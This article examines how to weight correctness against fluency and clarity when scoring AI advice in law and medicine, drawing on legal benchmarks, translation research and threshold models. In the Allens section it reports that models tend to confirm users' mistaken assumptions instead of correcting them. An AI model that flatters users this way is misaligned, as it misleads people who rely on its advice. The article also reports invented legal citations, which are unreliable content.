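# Weighting accuracy against fluency when scoring AI advice in law, medicine and other high-stakes fields

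## What is being scored when AI advice is marked for accuracy and style

Scoring AI advice means marking language models' answers to questions on which people may act, such as whether a tenant can end a lease early or what to do about a baby's fever. Law firms and medical researchers score answers to compare systems and judge whether any of them is safe to use. AI developers also use scores in training, so that a model learns to write whatever earns marks. Somebody has to decide how much the correctness of an answer should count relative to how it reads. Some people think correctness should outweigh nearly everything else. Others would give a substantial share of the marks to clarity, since advice that a reader cannot follow is of little use. Still others reject fixed shares and would have graders compare whole answers.

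### One question, four answers

If a parent asks whether an eight-month-old with a cough may have some honey, the right answer is no. Britain's NHS, in *Foods to avoid giving babies and young children*, tells parents not to give honey to children under a year old, because it sometimes carries bacteria whose toxins cause infant botulism. The California Department of Public Health, in *When to Avoid Honey*, warns that the illness can lead to paralysis and death if untreated, though it does not usually consider a single taste of honey risky. A wrong answer will therefore usually be harmless but will very occasionally do terrible harm.

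*Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how AI assistants take on traits from human characters, includes a test in which a parent must choose between mashed banana and honey for an infant's oatmeal. The four answers below are invented.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No honey. Baby under 1, can get infant botulism from it. After 1 is ok. | Honey ok for cough. Half a spoon in warm water, give at night. |
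| Fluent | No, please wait until your daughter is over a year old. Honey can carry bacteria that cause infant botulism, a serious illness in babies. A pharmacist can suggest something suited to her age. | Yes, a little honey is a gentle, natural way to soothe a cough. Stir half a teaspoon into warm water before bedtime, and your daughter should sleep more comfortably. |

An answer can be right or wrong, and fluent or plain, which gives four kinds of answer. Hardly anyone would dispute that the fluent right answer is the best and the plain wrong answer the worst. As long as correctness and style both count for something, the way a grader divides the marks affects only one of the six possible comparisons, the one between the plain right answer and the fluent wrong one. The plain right answer wins if nearly all the marks are for correctness, but if nearly all are for style, it loses to a fluent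 wrong answer, such as a well-written recommendation to feed honey to a baby.

### Substance and style

Substance covers whether an answer's claims are correct, supported, and complete enough to act on. Style is thewording and presentation of those claims, including fluency, readability, tone, format and length.

Fluency and clarity are both part of style, and people often confuse them. Fluency is how smooth and grammatical the text is. Clarity is how well the intended reader can understand the answer and see what to do. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality splits clarity in two in its checklist for patient leaflets. According to the agency's *What Is the PEMAT?*, material is understandable when people with varying levels of health literacy can process its key messages, and actionable when they can identify what to do. In *What is plain language?*, the International Plain Language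 Federation likewise defines plain language by whether intended readers can find, understand and use what they need. Only 7% of the roughly 485 ideas in the international standard based on this definition concern word choice.

A fluent answer can therefore be unclear. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, had physicians assess 888 chatbot answers and tag the faults they found. Their category for poor writing included answers so long that a patient was unlikely to see the critical fact at the end, and answers too technical for a typical patient to understand. An answer can have either fault and still be grammatical. A clumsy answer can also be clear, as the plain right answer about honey is to any parent. AHRQ warns that very understandable material can still be inaccurate, and its checklist does not assess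 accuracy or comprehensiveness. A parent who reads the fluent wrong answer about honey will know exactly what to do and may well do it.

Completeness is harder to place. In scoring advice it belongs with substance, because an omission can turn good advice into bad, although the Federation counts having all the information the reader needs as a feature of plain language, which makes sense for somebody designing a leaflet. The NHS's *Cough* suggests hot lemon and honey as a home treatment, and adds in brackets that the drink is unsuitable for babies under 1. Without that warning, the suggestion would still be sound for most people with a cough but dangerous for the parent in the example. Draelos and colleagues found much the same fault in real answers. Asked how to clear mucus from a child's throat, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave an answer whose writing needed no repair, but it suggested warm liquids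 such as soup or herbal tea without regard to the child's age. The reviewing physician noted that these are unsafe for infants and can cause fatal electrolyte imbalances.

Citations belong with substance as well. Citing a case means claiming that it exists and supports the point, and either claim can be false even when the reference is perfectly formatted. *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, from the law firm Linklaters, gives each answer up to 5 marks for substance ("is the answer right?"), 3 for citations and 2 for clarity. The citation marks depend on whether relevant statute, case law or regulations support the answer. In the first round, in October 2023, Linklaters found that some citations were fictional. The Australian firm Allens (2025) uses the same three headings in a companion benchmark and marks citations for their quality, correctness and accuracy.

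The Linklaters scheme is a simple rubric, meaning a written list of criteria for marking an answer, often with points for each. A criterion's weight is its share of the total, or the number of points it carries. Rubrics can be far more detailed than the scheme's three headings. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in law and finance, experts wrote separate criteria for every question and gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10. Negative weights penalise content an answer should not include, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

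The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the answer, then scores ten dimensions. Some, such as whether the result is correct, are clearly about substance, while others, such as terminology and organisation, are closer to style. Allens uses human graders despite the greater cost, arguing that they can pick up nuances in how a model handles each question.

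### The older distinction in machine translation

Machine translation researchers were already judging a text's content separately from its readability in the 1960s. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), written for ALPAC, a US advisory committee on language processing, John B. Carroll had 36 raters score sentences from six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Raters scored intelligibility on a nine-point scale. Carroll measured fidelity indirectly, by having raters take what meaning they could from the translated sentence, then read the original, or a careful English version of it, and judge how much that added. He considered the two qualities conceptually independent, since a translation can read well and be wrong, but the averaged ratings were very highly correlated, and only a few sentences fared differently on the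 two scales.

By the 1990s, machine translation was being marked for adequacy and fluency. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes the procedure that the US Advanced Research Projects Agency adopted after panels of professional translators proved too hard to assemble. To mark adequacy, English speakers judged how much of the information in each fragment of a professional translation appeared in the machine's version. To mark fluency, the same people judged whether each sentence of the machine's version read like good English. They did this without seeing the professional translation, so they did not know whether the content was accurate. The Linguistic Data Consortium later developed a five-point scale for each quality, according to the survey *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), and its fluency scale covered idiomatic word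 choice as well as grammar.

White and colleagues also gave their evaluators multiple-choice questions on what the texts said, and one result bears on the difference between fluency and clarity. Among the systems translating from Japanese in January 1994, LINGSTAT had the worst fluency score (0.114) but the best comprehension score (0.509), meaning that evaluators answered just over half the questions correctly after reading its output. This is a single case, and an odd one, because LINGSTAT also came last for adequacy. In French and Spanish, the top system led on all three measures.

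If adequacy and fluency always moved together, as they nearly did for Carroll, nobody would need to weigh one against the other. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of translation systems across five evaluation sets from 2023 and 2024. In 67 to 74% of pairs, one system beat the other on both qualities. In the remaining 26 to 33%, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, so any single overall score has to favor one quality over the other. These figures describe whole translation systems and can't be assumed to hold for legal or medical answers, but as in the honey example, the weighting affects which one ranks higher only when the two qualities conflict.

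Fluency has become a weaker clue to content than it was in 1966. Martindale and Carpuat noted in *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) that neural translation systems write more fluently than their predecessors, yet can produce smooth text unrelated to the source when their training data are thin or of the wrong kind. Fluency is a weaker clue still with chatbots, which developers tune on curated, polished responses after the initial training. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, describe the resulting style as polished in phrasing and highly regular in structure. A model that writes this way by default will write its errors this way too. Poor writing was the least common fault that the physicians working with Draelos and colleagues found in answers collected in late 2024 from models now well out of date. Fluent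 wrong answers, as in the honey example, are therefore easy to find, but a right answer as clumsy as the plain one above is now unusual. In practice, the right answer is more likely to lose style marks for being long, technical or heavily hedged.

### The weighted sum and its break-even point

The simplest way to combine the two marks is a weighted sum, in which strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another:

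score = w × substance + (1 − w) × style

Both marks run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on substance. Suppose a grader gives both right answers 1.0 for substance and both wrong ones 0.2. The wrong answers get a little credit because honey is a recognised cough remedy for older people. For style, the fluent answers get 1.0 and the plain ones 0.25.

| Answer | Substance | Style | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 0.9 |
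|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain right | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| Fluent wrong | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Plain wrong | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.225 | 0.21 | 0.205 |

The plain, correct answer leads by 0.8 on substance and trails by 0.75 on style. If w is the weight on substance, the two answers tie when w × 0.8 = (1 − w) × 0.75, which gives w = 0.75 / 1.55, or about 0.48. Below that weight, the dangerous answer scores higher. An even split puts the correct answer barely ahead, by 0.625 to 0.60, and a grader who gave it 0.15 for style instead of 0.25 would reverse the order. At w = 0.9 the scores are 0.925 and 0.28, a gap too wide for any plausible disagreement over style marks to close.

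The break-even weight depends as much on the marks each answer gets as on anyone's view of what matters. It would fall to 0.43 if a stricter grader gave the wrong answers nothing for substance. The meaning of "style" has a larger effect. If the rubric rewards clarity instead of fluency, the plain right answer might deserve 0.75 for style because its message is unmistakable, and the break-even weight would fall to about 0.24. Two people who agree that style should have 60% of the marks can therefore rank the same answers differently. The dangerous answer wins by 0.68 to 0.55 if style means fluency, but the plain right answer wins by 0.85 to 0.68 if it means clarity.

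Published schemes need to be read with the same care. The Linklaters rubric has w = 0.8 if citations count as substance, but it is an even split if they count as presentation. *MedUPS* (2026), a project on diagnosing uncommon medical cases, uses a weighted sum with no style term. An LLM judge marks each answer from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria, which are correctness, specificity, grounding in the case and completeness, weighted 3, 1, 2 and 1. The total is the reward in training. Other schemes do not use a weighted sum. They fail an answer that misses a required point, or cap its score, however well it reads.

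### Who is reading

Martindale and Carpuat point out that people who rely on a translation can easily judge its fluency but usually cannot know its adequacy. The same is true of the parent with the coughing baby, who probably wouldn't have needed to ask if they could tell that the advice was wrong. Draelos and colleagues stress that no clinician checks a chatbot's answer before it reaches a patient, who may discover that it was dangerous only after acting on it. Experiments can measure how often lay readers act on fluent errors.

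A doctor or lawyer can check an AI's advice. Allens assumes that lawyers will use the models alongside other tools, and that the amount of review will depend on the answers' average quality and how much they vary. Linklaters advised against using OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini 2.0 for English legal advice without expert supervision, but thought that with supervision they could be useful for a first draft or a cross-check. Both models are now old, but the difference supervision makes does not depend on the model. A supervised user loses some time checking a fluent error, while an unsupervised user may suffer much greater harm from it.

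Lay readers also have more to lose than specialists from poor clarity, so a lay audience does not by itself justify a higher w. A specialist can work through a correct answer full of jargon, but a parent may learn nothing from it. Lay readers do not need polish for its own sake, and a style mark that combines polish with clarity does not show how much of each an answer has.

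## The case for putting correctness first

People who would give correctness nearly all the marks are concerned with what happens when someone follows the advice. In law and medicine, a wrong answer can do irreversible harm. A claimant who trusts the wrong deadline may lose the right to sue, and a baby fed honey on bad advice could get botulism and die. Poor style seldom does comparable harm, since the reader of a dull but correct answer usually loses only some time and patience.

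Sometimes an error in either direction is serious. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a paper on when doctors should treat, uses the example of a patient who has had a blood clot. Anticoagulant drugs make another clot less likely, but they can cause major bleeding and even death. Nearly every such patient should take them for at least three months. After three to six months, whether to continue depends on how the risk of another clot compares with the risk of bleeding. An answer that gets this comparison wrong exposes the patient to the larger risk, however well it is written.

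Readers can also deal with poor writing more easily than with incorrect law. They can reread a clumsy paragraph, look up a term or ask the chatbot to put it more simply, but a wrong rule often gives them no reason to look further. In 2024 Allens put legal questions to several general-purpose models, much as a lay user might, including whether intellectual property rights could stop somebody reusing a price index. According to Linklaters' *Australia – Allens AI Australian Law Benchmark* (2024), Anthropic's Claude 2 answered that question by citing a nonexistent Australian case, Navitaire v Jetstar. The citation closely resembles that of a real English decision, Navitaire v easyJet, but with an Australian budget airline and an Australian court's abbreviation substituted. Even the real case, which concerned copyright in software, had little obvious bearing on the question. A lawyer who looked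 up the citation would soon find the problem, but to most other people it would look like any other citation.

Fluent writing may make errors in AI advice more harmful. A reader who cannot judge the law may judge the writing instead, and assume that a confident, well-organised answer comes from someone who knows the subject. If fluency makes people more likely to follow advice, including wrong advice, then giving marks for it rewards a quality that leads people to act on errors.

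### What Linklaters found

Linklaters made this last argument from its own test results. Its LinksAI benchmark has 50 questions from ten areas of practice, including contract, employment and tax. *The LinksAI English Law Benchmark* gives two examples of what a client might ask: how "reasonable endeavours" differ from "best endeavours", and whether copyright can protect a pile of bricks. The firm pitched the questions at the level of a specialist lawyer two years after qualifying. Senior lawyers from each area marked the answers for substance, citations and clarity.

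Linklaters' *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark* (2023) describes the first round, which tested OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Google's Bard. GPT-2 wrote nonsense, so the firm gave all its answers zero without marking them individually. GPT-3 scored 3.3 out of 10, GPT-4 scored 3.2 and Bard scored 4.4. The averages for each criterion must have excluded GPT-2, because its zeros would have pulled the total below 3.

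| Criterion | Marks available | Average mark | Proportion of available marks earned | Share of all marks earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 5 | 1.3 | 26% | 37% |
| Citations | 3 | 0.8 | 27% | 23% |
| Clarity | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 40% |
| Total | 10 | 3.5 | 35% | 100% |

Clarity accounted for 20% of the marks available but about 40% of the marks earned. For substance and citations, the models earned 2.1 marks out of 8, or 26%. If clarity had carried half the marks, and substance and citations had kept their relative weights, the same answers would have averaged 4.8 out of 10 without being any safer to follow.

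Linklaters gave the answers marks for clarity but argued that apparent clarity combined with technical inaccuracy "just makes their use more problematic", because clear, convincing answers have an air of authority they do not deserve. This was the judgment of experienced lawyers who had read the answers, but Linklaters did not test whether clients would trust a clear wrong answer more than a muddled one.

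The argument is also partly at odds with the firm's rubric. LinksAI adds clarity marks whether or not the answer is right, so a clear wrong answer can score up to two marks more than a muddled wrong one, even though Linklaters considers the clear one more dangerous. A rubric that followed the argument literally would award clarity marks only to correct answers, or deduct them from wrong ones. The low weight on clarity reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

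In February 2025 Linklaters gave Google's Gemini 2.0 a score of 6.0 and OpenAI's o1 a score of 6.4, mostly because of better substance and citations. Duncan's *Linklaters gives AI exam on English law* reports that the older models had invented cases or statutes in 47 of 150 answers, while the two newer models did so in 9%. That count excludes real authorities that the models cited inaccurately. Above the Law (2025) was unimpressed by the top score, remarking that doing better than other models is not enough when a company's survival depends on the legal work.

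According to the Law Gazette, Linklaters also found in the second round that the models' tendency to give clear answers led them to overstate the certainty of their advice. Where the law is unsettled, a plain yes is wrong, but a grader who marks clarity without knowing the law may well prefer it because it is easier to follow than "probably, but the courts have not decided".

Linklaters said it would repeat the exercise with GPT-5 and later models, but in November 2026 its page still listed February 2025 as the latest update. The scores are therefore out of date, but the argument about clearly written errors applies to any model that makes them.

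### The Australian companion benchmark

Allens uses the same 5, 3 and 2 marks in its test of AI answers on Australian law. *Breakthroughs and pitfalls* (Stiel, Chen and Tridgell, 2025) introduced the test's second edition in June 2025. A panel of 23 senior lawyers marked answers to 30 questions, and Allens put each question to each model three times to see how much the answers varied. The models included o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

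Allens reports that the average mark for substance rose from 1.92 out of 5 in 2024 to 4.3 in 2025, but no model averaged much more than 1.6 out of 3 for citations. In 23% of answers, the underlying case law or legislation was missing or made up. Scoring only whether the answer was right would have missed much of this problem. Lawyers need the authority behind an answer to check it, so poor citations make the remaining errors harder to catch.

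On a question about gene-editing patents, nearly every response referred to the "doctrine of equivalents", which is part of patent law in the United States and Britain but not in Australia, and some invented Australian cases to support it. A lay reader who compared two chatbots would probably have found matching answers. Allens also found that the models tended to confirm a question's assumptions instead of correcting them. Allens considers such tools safest when used by people with legal expertise, and the BBC's *'Hopeless' to potentially handy* reports a similar warning from Linklaters about lawyers who "don't already have a good idea of the answer".

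Allens publishes a description of what earns each mark. An entirely wrong answer gets nothing for substance, so it cannot score more than 5 even with perfect citations and clarity. A fully accurate, well-cited answer that is very difficult to read gets 8. To that extent, the scoring puts correctness first. But an answer with "a small number of errors" gets 3 for substance, and it can also reach 8 with full marks for citations and clarity. Allens calls a model's performance on a question high quality if its three attempts average 8 or more.

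A rubric that gives 80% of its marks to substance and citations can still let clarity make up for a few mistakes, and even one mistake can be serious. Advice about coughs might be sound except for recommending honey for babies, which could kill them. The rubric protects readers well against answers that are wrong throughout, but less well against a mostly good answer with one dangerous line.

The weights also made little difference to which model scored highest, because models that did well on one criterion generally did well on the others. In this benchmark, putting correctness first mattered mainly for the level of the scores and for individual answers.

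### When does fluency do more harm than good?

If fluency makes readers likelier to act, its effect depends on how often the advice is right. A simple model with invented numbers makes this precise. Suppose a reader acts on an answer with probability u, and the answer is right with probability p. Acting on right advice brings a benefit B, acting on wrong advice brings a loss L, and ignoring the advice counts as zero. The expected value of an answer is then:

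value = u × [pB − (1 − p)L]

Let B be 10 and L be 30, so that a mistake does three times as much harm as good advice does good. Suppose fluent writing raises u from 0.4 to 0.8. The value of a right answer then rises by 4, from 4 to 8, while the harm from a wrong answer rises by 12, from 12 to 24. Because the reader doesn't know whether the answer is right, the average effect across right and wrong answers matters.

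| Chance the answer is right (p) | Value if plain (u = 0.4) | Value if fluent (u = 0.8) | Effect of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2.4 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.4 | 4.8 | +2.4 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 6.4 | +3.2 |

Fluency changes only u, which multiplies the expression in square brackets, so it helps if the advice is worth following on average and hurts otherwise. The expression is positive when pB > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L / (B + L). With these figures, the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. It rises to 0.9 if the harm from a mistake is nine times the benefit, and to 0.99 if the harm is 99 times the benefit.

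Doctors have long had a formula of this kind. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat without further tests. The threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Replacing H with L gives the threshold above. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that clinicians have not used the model widely because its thresholds have typically looked implausibly different from the ones doctors use. They also note that patients may weigh benefits and harms differently. A patient who dreads bleeding more than another clot will want a higher chance of benefit before taking an anticoagulant.

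The medical version shows that doing nothing can be dangerous too, which the argument from unequal harm tends to overlook. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, but may treat for malaria even when it is not very likely, because malaria can kill quickly. Advice to take somebody with chest pain to hospital resembles the malaria case. If B is 90 and L is 10, the threshold is only 0.1, and persuasive writing does good on average even when the advice usually proves unnecessary. The case for distrusting polish is therefore strongest when wrong advice would lead someone to do something harmful or delay something urgent.

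The same threshold appears in a scoring method proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure scores best by guessing. It proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each error, while "I don't know" still scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than t. For a target of 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), which matches the ratio of loss to benefit in the example above.

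The Linklaters and Allens rubrics have no extra penalty for seriously harmful errors. On the Allens scale, an entirely wrong answer gets 0 for substance, and it can't score lower even if it would ruin the client. If scores should reflect how much harm an error can do, there is reason to go beyond weighting correctness heavily and to score a seriously wrong answer below no answer at all.

Setting the size of the penalty is harder. Kalai and colleagues agree that it might ideally reflect the likely harm, but call this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary confidence targets as long as the instructions state them. Developers have started training models to follow stated targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to answer or abstain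 according to the target. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed to produce distinct behaviour at different targets.

### Where the assumptions give way

The model depends on the assumption that fluency makes people more likely to act, which only experiments with readers can establish. If fluency has no such effect, u stays the same, and polish neither helps nor harms. The argument about clearly written errors would then fail, and the remaining reasons for putting correctness first would be that errors are serious and hard to detect. Those reasons would still justify giving substance a high weight, but not treating good writing as a hazard.

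In the model, readers also cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so fluency raises uptake of both equally. A reader who checks answers will act on fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose fluency still doubles uptake of right answers to 0.8, but checking limits uptake of wrong answers to 0.5. Fluency then adds 4 to the score for a right answer and subtracts 3 from the score for a wrong one, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.43. A careful lawyer would therefore probably benefit from good writing even if the system is mediocre.

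However, experts who can check AI advice do not always do so. Neilson (2026), in *Blame the chatbot*, reports that misuse of generative AI now appears regularly in Australian courtrooms and in the disciplinary investigations that follow. Lawyers are better placed than almost anybody to look up a case before relying on it. A benchmark designer who gives correctness less weight on the assumption that experts will check the advice is relying on a habit that some experts evidently lack.

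The most doubtful assumption is that the reader understands a correct answer. Suppose a quarter of the people who act on a correct but badly organised answer misread it and lose 30, as they would if it were wrong, while the rest gain 10. The average value of acting on it is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30, which is zero. If more than a quarter misread it, the answer does more harm than good.

This weakens the claim that readers can repair poor writing. They can repair dull writing because they notice that it is dull, but a parent who misreads a weekly dose as a daily one may notice nothing, just like a parent who reads an incorrect dose. The correctness-first position is therefore a good argument for giving few marks to polish, but a much weaker one for giving few marks to clarity. LinksAI and Allens do not settle the matter, because lawyers gave the clarity marks, which reveal little about whether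 a client would have understood the answer.

### What changes as systems become more accurate

As p rises, more advice passes the threshold, and fluency helps more often. In May 2026, Grok 4.3 ranked first on Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2*, a benchmark of questions about Canadian court cases, with 79.31% accuracy, while GPT 5.1 scored 73.42%. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because performance has saturated. If those percentages were the chance of getting good advice, and bad advice did three times as much harm as good advice did good, Grok 4.3 would sit just above the threshold of 0.75 and GPT 5.1 just below it. But answering questions about court documents differs from advising a client, and the three-to-one ratio is invented.

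A model's accuracy also varies from task to task. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a test of 23 models by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures, in which the models met only 30 to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services and did better at explaining the law. A model could therefore be well above the threshold when explaining an eviction notice but well below it when telling the tenant where to get help. If both answers read equally well, the tenant cannot tell which to trust. High average accuracy therefore does not make it safe to reward fluency on every kind of question.

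When accuracy is high and mistakes do only moderate harm, improving the writing can matter more than removing errors. With p = 0.95 and the original figures, removing every remaining error from plainly written answers would raise their average value from 3.2 to 4, a gain of 0.8. Leaving the errors in and doubling uptake through better writing would add 3.2, four times as much. A developer who could make only one of these improvements should choose the better writing, provided that it does double uptake.

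The result is very different if the harm from a mistake is 990 instead of 30. At the same 95% accuracy, doubling uptake would lower the average value of an answer by 16, while removing the errors would raise it by 20. As accuracy rises, the case for putting correctness first therefore weakens much sooner for everyday questions, such as how to word a complaint to a landlord, than for questions about drug doses.

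## The case for giving clarity a substantial share of the score

Advice is meant to change what somebody does, so a correct answer has failed if the reader misreads it or gives up halfway. A tenant who misses a court deadline because it was buried in the fifth paragraph is as badly off as one who was given the wrong date. People who would give clarity a substantial share of the marks want scores to reflect both kinds of failure.

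Clarity could matter a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. If an answer is right with probability p, and a reader understands a right answer with probability c, then the proportion of readers who learn the right thing to do is p × c. With invented values of 0.95 for p and 0.6 for c, that is 57%. Removing every error would raise it only to 60%, while raising c to 0.95 without fixing any errors would raise it to about 90%. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in a randomised trial, in which people using chatbots identified medical conditions much less often than the chatbots did alone.

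The calculation counts only successes, but clarity also makes wrong advice easier to follow, much as fluency does in the uptake model. The argument is therefore most persuasive for systems that are usually right.

### Hagan's criteria for legal answers

In *Measuring What Matters*, Margaret Hagan argues for giving clarity a substantial share of the score when AI answers legal questions from the public. Hagan directs Stanford's Legal Design Lab, which studies how people without lawyers deal with problems such as eviction and debt. She accepts that accuracy is necessary, but argues that an accurate answer with no next step is worth less than a slightly less precise one that tells the reader what to do.

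The Stanford Legal Design Lab started with 22 criteria that might affect whether an answer helps the person who asked. According to the lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, legal aid lawyers, staff of courthouse self-help centres and administrators of legal help websites reviewed this list for a 2023 paper. The lab then refined it through interviews and rating sessions with experts and members of the public. In one "rating game", described in the lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative*, justice professionals rated AI answers to real people's questions and explained their reasons aloud. The list now has 24 criteria in six categories.

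| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Presentation | Plain language, visual design, empathy, lack of toxicity, empowerment |
| Content coverage | Local relevance, actionable steps, legal explanation, referrals to services, referrals to forms and tools, citations, questions about missing facts |
| Content quality | Thoroughness, grasp of the problem, specificity, no misstatements of procedure, of law, or of paperwork and tools |
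| Source | Legal expertise, public-interest body, local organisation |
| Informed use | Advice to see a lawyer, warning of possible mistakes |
| Equity | Lack of demographic bias |

Only plain language and visual design concern clarity in the narrow sense of being easy to take in. Actionable steps and the two kinds of referral affect whether a reader can see what to do, although the lab counts them as content. Empathy and empowerment concern tone. The lab defines empowerment as language that makes a person more likely to deal with a legal problem instead of avoiding it.

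*Measuring What Matters* draws on 46 community members who tried AI legal help tools and commented on their usefulness and trustworthiness, 21 legal professionals who ranked the criteria by importance, and legal experts who assessed real AI answers. Hagan reports that users and experts both gave citations a lower priority. Most users do not read them and would rather have practical guidance that is easy to understand. Linklaters, by contrast, gives citations three marks out of ten and clarity two. The difference is partly due to the audience, since a lawyer can look up a case and a tenant usually won't. Hagan adds that citations can still help a tenant verify an answer or show a landlord that the tenant knows the law.

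Experts and the public seem further apart on warnings. The Stanford Legal Design Lab reports that lawyers and regulators routinely call disclaimers essential, but Hagan found that too many disclaimers can discourage people from acting. Most people who look for legal help online have no lawyer to consult, so an answer that mostly tells them to consult one doesn't help them much. Hagan (2024), in *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, argues that hearing directly from the public can counterbalance experts' claims about what people need.

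Interviews and rankings show what people value in an answer, but not whether they would understand it or do the right thing afterwards. A reader may well prefer an answer that is easy to read but misleading. Hagan notes that users tend to trust AI answers by default, and considers partly true answers more dangerous than completely wrong ones. The most harmful errors in the study concerned procedure, such as filing deadlines, court names and the steps to follow.

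An actionable answer has to contain those details. One of Hagan's examples of a poor answer tells a tenant only that the landlord is violating state law. The better one tells the tenant to file a response soon, often within seven days, cautions that the period may differ, and links to forms and a local legal aid service. If the real deadline were five days, a tenant who overlooked the caution could lose the case by following the better answer. The poor answer doesn't carry that risk because it gives no deadline. An answer that tells people what to do therefore needs to be more accurate about procedure, and it is risky to accept one that is "slightly less precise" about it.

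Hagan's two examples also differ more in content than in clarity. The sentence about the landlord is clear, but the tenant needs more information, so a grader who counts completeness as part of substance would mark it down. Hagan's point about withholding rent is similar. Many states let tenants withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, but tenants can easily do it incorrectly, and many landlords respond by starting an eviction. An answer that states the right without the risk leaves out something the tenant needs. Much of Hagan's evidence therefore supports a more demanding test of substance, with marks for next steps and practical risks. The case for separate clarity marks rests more on the preference for plain language and the finding that a long series of warnings puts people off.

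### The professional duty to explain

Human advisers must explain their advice. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.4*, part of a model code for US states, a lawyer must explain as much as a client reasonably needs to "make informed decisions" about the case. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) contain the same requirement. New Hampshire Courts' *Rule 1.4. Client Communications* also requires lawyers to explain the practical as well as legal aspects of the case, and alternative courses of action. A New Hampshire lawyer who told a tenant about the right to withhold rent, but not about the likely eviction case, would have trouble meeting that standard.

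The duty has limits. According to the association's commentary, reproduced on the New Hampshire page, the usual client is a "comprehending and responsible adult", and how much a lawyer should explain depends on the kind of advice. When there is time, a lawyer should go through all the important provisions of a proposed agreement before the client accepts it, but ordinarily need not describe trial strategy in detail.

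British doctors have a comparable duty. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a diabetic woman whose baby had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk, believing that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The baby was injured. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. It added that the information must be comprehensible, and that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" she cannot be expected to grasp.

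The court decided the case on what the obstetrician left out, so its remark about comprehensibility was not decisive. But its reasoning applies to unclear explanations too, because a patient who cannot follow an explanation is no better able to choose than one who never received it. The court also distinguished the skill of explaining risks from the medical expertise needed to assess them, which is a reason to doubt that specialists are the best judges of how clear an answer is to everybody else.

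These duties set a minimum. Lawyers must explain as much as is reasonably necessary, and doctors must take reasonable care. They earn no credit under these rules for explaining more elegantly, and a clear explanation does not excuse bad advice. The law is therefore a better precedent for failing unclear answers than for giving clarity 30 or 40% of the marks.

### How two benchmarks mark clarity

Li and Wu (2025), in *LegalEval-Q*, criticize legal benchmarks for concentrating on factual accuracy and largely neglecting clarity, coherence and terminology. They argue that a model can do well on such a benchmark while writing answers that are correct but awkward or hard to read.

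Their alternative uses two models to score answers to questions about Chinese law. The first, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, writes a comment on the answer and a one-line conclusion. The second reads the answer, comment and conclusion and predicts a score from 0 to 100. Li and Wu trained the pair on answers from models of very different sizes, along with some answers deliberately paired with the wrong questions. AI tools helped draft the training comments and scores, and human experts reviewed them. Li and Wu then ran 49 models on 60 questions.

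The resulting score does not isolate clarity, because the comments cover content, including professional accuracy, as well as structure and language. Even so, accuracy may not count for much. On a question about the sentences for illegally crossing the border, a small Qwen model cites the wrong article of the criminal code and gives a basic sentence of up to five years. An answer from DeepSeek-V3, which scored 96, correctly gives up to one year. The small model's answer was still judged a pass, though a very basic one.

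The rankings raise the same doubt. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 92.7, about a point behind DeepSeek-R1, which is roughly 400 times larger. The smaller model is unlikely to know Chinese law nearly as well, so the score probably depends much more on how an answer reads than on its content. Li and Wu also did not check whether people understood the high-scoring answers better. They are right that a benchmark can overlook bad writing, but their way of correcting for this may mostly measure polish.

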